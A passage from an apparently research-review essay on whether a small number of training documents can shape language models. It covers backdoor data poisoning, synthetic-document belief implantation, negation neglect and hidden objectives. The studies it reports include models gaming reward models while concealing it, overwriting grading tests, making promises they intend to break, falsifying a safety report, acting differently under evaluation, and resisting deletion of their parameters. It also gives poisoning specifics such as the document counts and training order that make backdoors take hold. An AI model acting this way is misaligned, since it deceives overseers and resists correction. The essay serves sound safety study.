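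But "clean data" covers two kinds of example here, and only one of them grew. The dataset contained poisoned examples (a harmful request with the trigger, followed by compliance), refusals (a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal) and harmless examples (ordinary instructions and answers). The researchers always used exactly as many refusals as poisoned examples. All the extra data consisted of harmless examples. With 100 poisoned examples, the composition was as follows:

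| Total | Poisoned | Refusals | Harmless | Poisoned share of all examples | Poisoned share of harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 10% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 1% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 100 | 99,800 | 0.1% | 50% |

The experiment therefore shows that 100 times more examples about other things made little difference. It did not test 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 refusals. The backdoor might survive that too, since the model could use the trigger to tell the two kinds of request apart.

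One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. When a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, the model refused 93% of the time.

Souly and colleagues also had a program search for a simple formula that fits the Llama results. With N poisoned examples among D in total, and the attack success rate written as a fraction, it found

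attack success rate = 0.86 × D^(−0.86^N)

As N grows, 0.86^N shrinks towards zero. This is the exponent on D, so the size of the dataset matters less and less. Under the formula, keeping the same success rate when D rises from 1,000 to 100,000 takes only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that slightly different data, or different permitted mathematical operations, could have produced another formula. Even so, this one gives a good idea of how little dataset size mattered, since the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of D.

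The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama to comply with harmful requests, but the number was again about the same for large and small datasets. When they also trained it to switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

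The German runs do not have the problem with the refusals. All the clean examples were English questions with English answers, so the opposite behaviour became about 100 times more common in the data, yet the backdoor still formed. However, the trigger occurred only in poisoned examples, and clean text without the trigger may not compete with those examples at all, as the intermediate view holds.

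Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found much the same with another fine-tuning backdoor. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed near 50 in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They too added one refusal for every poisoned example, so their result has the same gap.

### When the other text does matter

A fixed number is a good summary as long as planted and ordinary documents are thoroughly mixed. Changing the arrangement changes the number.

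One such change is to put many planted documents into the same batch. In the Pythia experiments, planted documents made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each batch that contained any, and higher densities required more documents to install the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends partly on the number of successive training steps that include planted text. Training takes one step per batch, so 100 planted documents affect one step if they share a batch and ten if they are spread over ten batches. If this is right, the document count is partly a proxy for the number of those steps. The result is also a problem for proportional exposure, because a higher share within the batch made each document less effective.

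The order of the training documents also matters. After the language-switching backdoor was fully in place, Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia model on ordinary text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate slowly declined, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents earlier. In a run from the latest copy of the model, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so the rate fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. This slow forgetting may help explain the main result. In the corpus of the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were on average a billion tokens apart, so a model that forgot quickly would have lost the effect of each one before it reached the next.

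Order had a larger effect in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples and refusals first and the harmless examples after them, the backdoor had almost disappeared by the time Llama had gone through 100,000 harmless examples. The same kind of harmless examples made hardly any difference when mixed in. When the poisoned examples came last, 100 or more worked well but 20 did not, although 20 were enough at the beginning. The model also needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 harmless ones than after 10,000. The researchers say they have no good explanation for this.

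Training on text that targets the backdoor removes it much faster. After poisoning GPT-3.5-turbo with 90 or 180 examples of the German switch, Souly and colleagues trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples brought the attack success rate below 30%. In the Pythia model, 2,000 of them reduced it almost to zero. The examples did not need to contain the trigger.

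The number of documents needed also depends on the learning rate. For the German switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, with 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. So the figure of 250 holds for one kind of gibberish document under one training setup. It bears on proportional exposure because it stayed about the same as the corpus grew.

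### From the backdoor to the general thesis

Opponents of the diffuse account can now argue as follows.

1. According to proportional exposure, a kind of text influences a model in proportion to its share of the training data.
2. If the number of such documents stays the same while the corpus grows 22-fold, their influence should therefore fall 22-fold.
3. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents installed the backdoor in every model, although the share fell 22-fold.
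4. Larger models don't explain this away, because the number needed also stayed about the same when only the corpus grew.
5. So proportional exposure is false of this backdoor.
6. Training applies the same procedure to every document, whether it teaches a backdoor or a broad trait.
7. So proportional exposure is false in general, and false of broad traits in particular.

The argument is sound through step 5. Step 4 has direct support only over a fourfold range of corpus sizes in pretraining, but within that range a larger share of the corpus sometimes failed where a smaller share worked, and the Pythia and fine-tuning runs support the same conclusion. This is enough to refute the universal claim. It is less certain that 250 documents would be enough for a current corpus. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix, at 5.93 trillion tokens, is about 23 times the size of the largest corpus that Souly and colleagues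 used. That is about the same ratio as between the largest and smallest corpora in their main runs, so applying the result to Olmo 3 requires a large extrapolation.

Theory partly explains why such tiny shares work, but it doesn't yet predict a fixed number. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. An attacker takes a fraction π of one class, gives those points the wrong label, and shifts them a distance α in some direction. The shift serves as the trigger, and α is its strength. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the α needed for a given success rate scales as π^(−1/2). If it can also learn a feature that responds to the trigger, α scales as only π^(−1/4). For a 22-fold smaller share, the trigger would have to be about 4.7 times as strong with the straight boundary and about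 2.2 times as strong with the learned feature. The share still matters in this model, though much less than one might expect, and it isn't clear what trigger strength would mean in text.

Step 6 is true, but step 7 doesn't follow from it. The same procedure can have different results depending on how much text the corpus contains about the same prompts. In Ren's analysis, a document's effect on a prediction depends on how similar the two are and on what the model already predicts. A trigger that occurs nowhere else in the corpus is an extreme case in both respects, unlike honesty.

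There is also evidence that some effects of corrupted text increase steadily with its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model predicts ordinary text after training on a partly corrupted corpus. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. This is a measure of damage to everything the model writes, which is closer in breadth to a trait than a backdoor is. However, each comparison used the same number of training tokens for the corrupted and the clean model, so a larger share also meant more corrupted text. The law is compatible with a diffuse account, but it can't show that the share is a better measure than the count.

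Souly and colleagues make their claim about poisoning and do not extend it to broad traits. They recommend that researchers analyse poisoning attacks by the number of planted examples instead of the percentage, and they call the backdoors they tested a narrow subset. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also presents the work as a finding about data poisoning in its announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*. Souly and colleagues did not test backdoors in agents, which *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since examined.

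The closest thing to a trait in either group's pretraining experiments is an attack that Zhang and colleagues call belief manipulation, which needs no trigger. They planted dialogues that favoured one product over another or got a factual comparison backwards. The poisoned models tended to give the same answers when asked about those pairs, even after post-training. But the attack used 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, and the researchers tested smaller amounts only with the gibberish backdoor.

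## Beliefs about the world implanted with synthetic documents

Researchers who want a model to hold one particular false belief usually train it on more than the roughly one million tokens that Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison. They do this after all the other training, in a run that contains little else. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) presents the method as a tool for safety research. For example, a malicious model that wrongly believes human reviewers skip certain lines of code might hide its sabotage there, where its developers know to look.

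Most experiments with this method use thousands or tens of thousands of documents about a single claim, and those documents make up half or more of the training run. These experiments therefore don't show, as the 250-document backdoor does, that a small amount of text can change a model.

### From a false claim to a trained model

The process starts with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, bakers in that world preheat the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F and put frozen butter in the batter. The description also gives reasons and consequences, because a bare claim leaves too many questions unanswered, such as whether a year would still last as long if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

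A language model condenses the description into key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it online, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and turns each type into more specific ideas. It then writes several documents for each idea and revises them. Slocum and colleagues' documents average about 500 tokens, and a set of 40,000 cost about $80.

The last step is to train a model on the documents as if they were web pages, without instructing it to believe them. Wang and colleagues usually start with a model already trained as an assistant, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and train it on the full set of documents once. Afterwards, the assistant recommends baking cakes at 450°F in ordinary conversation, although it saw no conversations about cakes during this training.

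Models trained this way tend to bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. One model, trained on a false account of how an ALS drug won approval, mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues therefore added an equal number of ordinary web pages to the training data. They also put the same short marker at the start of every synthetic document and did not train the model to predict it. This taught the model to associate constant talk about the fact with the marker.

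### Measuring belief

Simple questions are a weak test. Wang and colleagues also showed the model the true and false accounts together and asked which was more likely. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but picked the real law when shown both.

The smart oven and the bakery's maintenance budget are examples of a second kind of test, in which the model has to use the claim without being asked about it. To test whether the model would stick to the claim when challenged, Slocum and colleagues told it that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. These challenges can distinguish belief from pretence, because a model that was only told to pretend did well on simple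 questions but much worse once it had to scrutinise its answers.

The third measure uses probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether the statement the model is processing is true. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false.

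They also tried a harder version, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a single smaller model and did not implant another 20. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the last. If the implanted false facts shared some mark of falsehood inside the model, this probe had a good chance of finding it.

### Which claims take hold

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one per model, in Llama 3.3 70B. Each model trained on 40,000 synthetic documents (about 20 million tokens) and 40,000 web pages. The claims fell into four groups by plausibility:

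| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Harder probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Holds | Detected none |
| Event shortly before that | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Holds | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly holds | Detected |
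| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often breaks | Detected |

A probe that detects implanted beliefs doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them, because the probe may have picked up a quirk of the documents. For instance, the synthetic texts used words of surprise much more often than web pages do.

Implanting the cake claim worked better than one might expect, given that Wang and colleagues class it as egregiously false. In one case, Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Across six claims, more reasoning did not consistently weaken belief, and the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training for reasoning gives models little incentive to question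 what they already believe.

A claim's prior plausibility can be measured before any documents are written. Slocum and colleagues gave the unmodified model multiple-choice questions and recorded how much probability it assigned to the false answer. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures of belief. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

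A simplified calculation shows why the starting point should matter. Suppose that each of N documents raises the log-odds of the false claim by the same amount w:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + N × w

To reach even odds, a claim that starts at 1 to 100 needs its log-odds raised by 4.6, and one that starts at 1 to 10,000 needs 9.2, or twice as many documents. Real training steps don't all have the same effect, so the ratio shouldn't be taken literally. But pretraining sets the starting odds, and in this respect the results favour the diffuse account and count against the idea that some fixed number of documents is enough whatever else the model has read.

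Plausibility is less simply related to the size of the change. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports probe readings from two smaller Llama models trained on 40,000 cake documents. The probability of the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.27 to 0.80 in the 3-billion-parameter model. Across several false claims, related statements with initial probabilities near 0 or 1 moved more than those in the middle. This is compatible with the findings of Slocum and colleagues, because the probability of an unlikely claim can rise a lot without the model coming to believe it. Statements near 0 or 1 also have more room to move in one direction.

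In the smaller model, the change spread to statements that would be more likely if the cake claim were true. Their probability rose by 0.27 on average, whereas in the larger model it fell by 0.02. Slocum and colleagues did find indirect effects in a much larger model, but they measured these effects by the model's answers.

In the same experiments, training also changed how the probe rated statements unrelated to cakes. Before training, the probe gave plainly true statements a probability 0.88 higher than plainly false ones in the 8-billion-parameter model. This gap fell to 0.78 after training on the cake documents and to 0.67 after training on 80,000 documents claiming that the results of arithmetic depend on location. Dialogues about booking flights left the gap unchanged, but mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so false content can't be the only cause. *Can you make models believe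 false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) reports a related loss. Models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. Training only on a single topic can evidently have broad effects.

### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues tested sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens). At 10,000, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on direct questions, while belief in blatant falsehoods kept growing up to 40,000. Wang and colleagues also found that belief increased with the number of documents in every model they tried.

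Some of these documents can be repeats. Slocum and colleagues trained on 2,000 distinct documents, repeating each about 20 times, and compared this with training on 40,000 distinct documents for the same number of steps. The repeated documents implanted the more plausible claims about as well. For the less plausible claim about skipped lines of code, belief on open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

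Variety had a different effect. Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 paraphrases of a single description with 40,000 documents written from many different prompts. The paraphrases worked about as well on direct questions, but the varied documents worked much better when the model had to apply the claim indirectly. If broad traits are like beliefs in this respect, a few hundred near-copies of a text might teach a model to repeat what it says without changing much else.

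Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and were consistent with each other, but their realism and the apparent authority of the people they quoted made little difference. Machine-written text also doesn't seem to be unusually effective. Wang and colleagues collected real news about true events that the model hadn't yet learned of, and found that training on synthetic documents taught the model about such events about as well as training on the same number of tokens of real news.

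Later researchers have used both smaller and larger sets. *Propensities Please* (2026) typically used 1,000 documents totalling 2 million tokens, and found good recall after about 1 million tokens. Its usual learning rate was 50 times the one Wang and colleagues used for open models, though, and recall is an easier test than resistance to challenge. One run used only 220,000 tokens, about half as many as the 250 gibberish documents contained. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a set of about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. These documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

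The table gives the usual amounts. Token counts marked "roughly" are estimates from typical document lengths.

| Experiments | Synthetic documents per run | Synthetic tokens | Share of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 40,000 (range 10,000 to 80,000) | roughly 20 million | 100% |
| Slocum and colleagues | 40,000 | 20 million | 50% |
| *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* | 40,000 to 80,000 | roughly 20 to 40 million | 100% |
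| Sutradhar and Roger, one fact per model | 10,000 | roughly 4 million | 100% |
| *Propensities Please* | 1,000 | 2 million | 100% |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | 56,000 | 200 million | 50% |

Belief appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, which is 8 to 40 times the 250 used in the backdoor experiments. The difference in share of the training text is far greater. The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for Souly and colleagues' largest model, and a 50% share is about 300,000 times that.

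The share is large only when pretraining is left out. In a corpus the size of the Olmo 3 mix, 40,000 documents would be about 0.001%. But the effect of post-training is evidence against weighting all documents equally regardless of when the model trains on them, and so are the beliefs about cakes. Suppose a model was trained on a million pages recommending 350°F and then on 40,000 recommending 450°F. Equal weights would lead it to recommend 450°F about 4% of the time, but the trained models do so much more often. Giving recent text more weight would explain this, because the recent text was largely about baking at 450°F.

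The false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted are a better reason to doubt that beliefs depend on their share of the training text, since each made up only about 0.001% of the pretraining text. That was about a million tokens, which is also the lower end of the range in which Slocum and colleagues saw belief appear, at a share about 50,000 times higher. The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because Zhang and colleagues planted dialogues that resembled their test questions, and they didn't look for indirect effects.

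### Mixing in ordinary text

A direct test would keep the number of documents fixed and add other text. Slocum and colleagues did this on a small scale by mixing in one web page for each document. The models then mentioned the claim less often where it was irrelevant, but the added text had little effect on the belief.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied whether narrow training leaves marks that an outsider can read. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in its internal activity over the first five tokens of each text. For a model trained on the cake documents, this difference corresponded to words such as "culinary", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking. When they added the difference to the model's activity, the model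 produced recipes in reply to unrelated requests.

Minder and colleagues tested whether another AI system could use the traces to work out what a model had been trained on. They used 33 models, 20 of them trained on synthetic documents about false facts. With the traces and five questions to each model, the system identified the general topic for 91% of the models. Without the traces, it identified the topic for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

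They attribute the trace to overfitting. If every document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always predicting text about baking. When they removed the trace from the models' activity, predictions got worse on the synthetic documents and, in two of three models, better on ordinary web text.

They then kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 web pages, lowering the synthetic share to between 91% and 33%. Even the smallest addition weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the AI system could no longer reliably identify the topic, and with twice as much web text as synthetic text, the model's steered output was close to normal. Belief also declined, considerably in Llama 3.2 1B but much less in the other two models, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

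The general pull towards baking, which affected the processing of unrelated text, therefore depended heavily on the documents' share of the run, while the belief about baking depended on it much less, at least in two of the models. This is roughly what we would expect if the number of documents matters for narrow effects and their share matters for broad ones. But a pull towards one topic is not a trait like honesty, the models were small, and the share fell only about threefold, compared with 50-fold in the Pythia backdoor runs.

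The added text was also poorly suited to settling the dispute, because random web pages seldom mention oven temperatures and so rarely contradict the cake documents. A better test would mix in pages that recommend 350°F.

### Documents that deny their own claim

The documents described so far all treated the false claim as true. In 2026, researchers tried documents that warned readers the claim was false, and found an effect they called negation neglect. One of the six false claims they used was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Each document told the story as fact, but several sentences before and after it said the story was made up.

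Fine-tuning on these documents raised a large Qwen model's average belief in the six claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. The same documents without warnings raised it to 92.4%. The model could understand the warnings, since it accepted the claims only 15.3% of the time when the documents with warnings were put in its prompt instead.

Belief depended heavily on how the documents denied the claim. When they also gave the true version, such as the name of the real winner, average belief was 39.9%. When they denied the claim within the sentence itself ("did not win"), belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for another. In a small follow-up, the pseudonymous writer gabeorosan found that a flat denial had little effect, but belief fell significantly when the text attributed the story to a known fiction author or had a credible expert reject it.

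This result is hard to reconcile with any account in which models learn from the balance of what their training text asserts, because all the documents with warnings counted against the claim. It fits much better with an account in which training makes particular word sequences more likely. A sentence saying that Sheeran won raises the probability of "won" after his name, wherever the warning appears, whereas a sentence saying that he "did not win" raises the probability of those words instead.

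Word sequences can't fully explain the belief, because a model could learn to tell the story only after a warning and deny it everywhere else. The researchers trained a model to do this by adding examples in which it denied the claim in conversation. It learned to predict the documents just as well, but its belief in the claim soon returned when they removed those examples and continued training. They conclude that training favours the simpler solution, which is to treat the claim as true.

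Competing text seems to make a difference. One of the researchers recalled an unpublished run in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more outrageous claims, the supporting documents were not enough, and belief ended up close to zero. This is only a recollection, but it is the closest thing to the missing test with pages that recommend 350°F.

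The effect also matters for self-fulfilling misalignment. If models neglect warnings in pretraining too, an essay that describes a deceptive AI in order to condemn it might still train a model to deceive. But the experiments trained models repeatedly on one invented story, late in training. Pretraining includes many other pages about the same subjects, and models learn from those pages that Hogwarts is fictional, even though the novels contain no such statement.

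## Beliefs about itself and hidden objectives implanted with synthetic documents

Unlike a false belief about oven temperatures, a model's belief about itself could affect almost anything it does, so a limited set of documents might produce a broad trait by implanting such a belief. But the model would have to act on the belief, and it isn't obvious why it would. Training on the sentence "Pangolin answers in German" makes that English sentence more probable, but it gives the model no German to imitate.

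### Acting on a description

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether models act on such sentences anyway. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its calling code. The training text contained no examples of these tasks. The researchers then asked the model questions under each chatbot's name and checked whether it did what the description implied.

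After training on 300 copies of one sentence about each chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Even small models could learn to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder, and larger models were better at it.

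In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant", and the model had to combine the description of Pangolin with separate sentences about the company that made it. The best average score was 9%, although with one prompt GPT-3 answered most questions in German. That prompt shared no keywords with the sentences about German, so matching words can't explain the German answers. On the persona selection model, the sentences are further evidence about a character.

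Descriptions have much less effect when the training data also contains examples of the opposite behaviour. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model on conversations in which the assistant refused questions about injured body parts and answered questions about broken objects. They added statements, phrased in 200 ways, that it should answer questions about certain other body parts. The statements multiplied the odds of an answer by about 1.8. They compare this to a rise from 1% to 3%, although multiplying the odds by 1.8 would raise 1% to slightly under 2%. In a second task, the effect grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

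The reliability of a source can also matter, not just the number of statements. Berglund and colleagues had two invented news outlets give conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, with an equal number from each outlet, and added text that confirmed one outlet or the other for 40 of the chatbots. When that text supported one outlet three quarters of the time, the model adopted that outlet's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. However, this test only measured which description the model recalled, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

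Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a real model in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints to Python code only when someone is testing it. Type hints are optional notes about the kind of data a function handles. Marks and colleagues report that the model then did add type hints when it had been told, or could infer, that it was under evaluation. This resembles a backdoor, except that the trigger is a situation instead of a phrase. The documents were not solely responsible for the behavior, because Hua and colleagues also reinforced type hints in evaluations during a second training stage.

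A belief can also affect behaviour that the training text never describes. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), the training text described only what the model is, without any preferences, intentions or actions. One version learned that it is its parameters and ends when they no longer exist, and it declined more often when a maintainer proposed deleting them. Behaviour moved in the predicted direction in 72 of 75 comparisons across five models. The models protected whatever they had learned to identify with, and became more willing to accept changes to other things. This effect is broader than a habit of adding type hints, but narrower than a general drive for self-preservation.

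### A hidden objective

The best-known attempt to implant a goal is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025), an Anthropic paper that shares only some of its authors with the persona selection model. The researchers wanted a model with a secret goal so that others could practise finding it. The goal was to do whatever reward models rate highly. A reward model is a program that scores an assistant's answers during post-training, and the assistant can learn bad habits when those scores are wrong.

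The model acquired this goal in two steps. First, it trained on synthetic documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Then it trained on conversations in which an assistant exploited 47 of these flaws. Further training taught it not to reveal what it was doing. In tests, the model also exploited the five flaws left out of the second step.

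The effects of the two steps cannot be separated for the 47 flaws, because the model had both read about them and practised exploiting them. The other five are more informative because no conversation demonstrated them, so the model could have learned of them only from the documents. The later training reinforced the habit of acting on such knowledge. This is good evidence that the model had learned something more general than 47 separate habits, although five is a small number of tests.

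An earlier experiment by Berglund and colleagues shows this division of labour most clearly because it included a control. They fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the chatbot descriptions, but removed the sentences about Pangolin from one copy's data. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies on writing film reviews as Pangolin. A positive review earned up to 1 point and a review in German earned 10, though the prompt was in English and didn't mention German. After 500 steps, the copy trained on the Pangolin sentences answered in German 88% of the time. The other copy never obtained the larger reward, and its reviews only became more positive.

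A few hundred sentences therefore determined the outcome of much more powerful training. After reinforcement learning, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the habit no longer depended on the description that had started it. Opponents of the diffuse account could reasonably cite this as a way for a little text to have a large effect. But it works only if the reward favours what the text describes, and here the researchers had set up such a reward.

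In the auditing exercise, four teams investigated the Anthropic model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Their methods included searching the training data, prompting the model in unusual ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its parameters or training data, and did not find the objective. Another technique from this work has the model write the user's next message, which might reveal something it had learned to hide when writing as the assistant.

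Objectives that come from documents may be unusually easy to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Some models trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which an assistant called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Others trained on 3,000 example conversations and an equal number of ordinary ones. Both methods worked when the prompt identified the model as PRISM-4. But the models trained on documents confessed more readily, even after training against confession. With the best tool, an AI investigator identified their behaviour in 83% to 87% of attempts, but did much worse on the models trained on conversations.

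### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which can appear in many kinds of task, and measured it before any further training. They wrote one set of documents in which Claude follows the user's intent and never exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and another in which Claude wants to maximise its reward and always exploits such flaws when it can. Both sets discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it.

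The researchers continued the training of several pretrained models on one set or the other. They then gave the models tasks that tempted them to cheat, along with examples of good behaviour. The table gives the percentage of responses that involved reward hacking for the two most capable models:

| Model | Before | After "never" documents | After "always" documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
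| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |

The results were less consistent in smaller models. The "always" documents did not increase reward hacking in one of them, and the "never" documents did not reduce it in another.

The effects also reached other behaviours. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on the "always" documents then behaved more deceptively and agreed more often with users' political views. It tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. Among experiments whose documents only describe a behaviour, this one comes closest to producing a broad trait, because several kinds of misconduct increased together without a trigger. However, the tests encouraged misconduct, since the tasks were slightly leading and the models were told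 in their prompts that nobody overseeing them could read their working notes.

More realistic post-training almost completely removed the increase in deceptive behaviour and test overwriting. Some smaller differences in reward hacking and political flattery remained, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. In a side experiment, supervised fine-tuning reduced talk of maximising reward to very low levels in every model. Reinforcement learning that allowed cheating then increased it again, by much more in models trained on the "always" documents. As with Pangolin, the documents affected the results of later training, even though their effect had been hard to see beforehand.

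### The same documents in different models

Hu and colleagues' "always" documents describe a model that behaves badly, so a model trained on them might simply imitate it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using documents that describe only what various authorities want, never how a model responds. One authority is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers in reinforcement learning.

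Højmark and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model already cares about the grader's opinion. Changing one belief wouldn't be enough, because the model might assume that others share the same preference. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership favoured it too, and adopted it. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures how far the model follows the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

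They applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In the main test, the model can finish a coding task only with a certain tool, but to obtain the necessary permissions it must promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
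| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents were the same in both rows, so they can't explain why the difference grew from 16 points to 78. The model had changed, having gone through far more reinforcement learning. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore changed little, while the opposite belief made the model much more honest. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a safety report.

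Some of the late version's reasoning shows how a belief led to an action. In one case, the model recalled from the documents that the leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It then predicted that the grader would run the unit tests and mark an honest admission of failure as wrong, so it made the promise, intending to break it. The documents gave the model a fact to use in its reasoning, but its focus on the grader did not come from them.

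An experiment with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b supports this interpretation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained one copy by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues then trained the original and the cheating copy on documents about neutral matters of coding style. Reversing the grader's preference changed how often the original used a certain style by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 for the cheating copy, although the documents didn't mention the kind of cheating it had learned.

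### How much text it took

These experiments show that a deliberate, concentrated source can give a model a belief about itself, and that the model can use such a belief in pursuing an objective. Most of them used far more text than the backdoor experiments did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses documents to teach a model to output a marker. Its recipe, which may be the largest by document count, calls for 75 document types per key fact, 40 ideas per type and up to ten documents per idea.

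| Experiments | Synthetic text |
| --- | --- |
| Berglund and colleagues | 300 short paraphrases per chatbot |
| Højmark and colleagues | 4,600 documents (10 million tokens) per belief, two beliefs per run |
| *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* | 3,000 to 30,000 documents per key fact |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 40,000 documents per behaviour |
| Hu and colleagues | 92.3 million tokens for four facts, or 149.9 million for seven, read three times |

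Researchers chose most of these amounts, and the minimum needed could be much lower. Hu and colleagues call their large volume of text a key limitation. They saw changes at their first checkpoint, after about 14 million tokens, and most of the effect within 59 million. Even 14 million tokens is more than 30 times the length of the 250 gibberish documents.

The Pangolin sentences are the exception. A small amount of text was enough there, since 300 sentences probably contain no more than about 10,000 tokens. But the effect was narrow, the model usually failed, and the prompt in the main test included the chatbot's name, which worked much like a trigger. The sentences also made up a substantial part of a small fine-tuning set, and 300 of them might have no effect on behaviour in a full pretraining corpus.

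None of these experiments systematically tested whether the number of documents needed stays constant as other text is added. Højmark and colleagues did find that the amount of synthetic text affected the results, so they kept it the same in every run.

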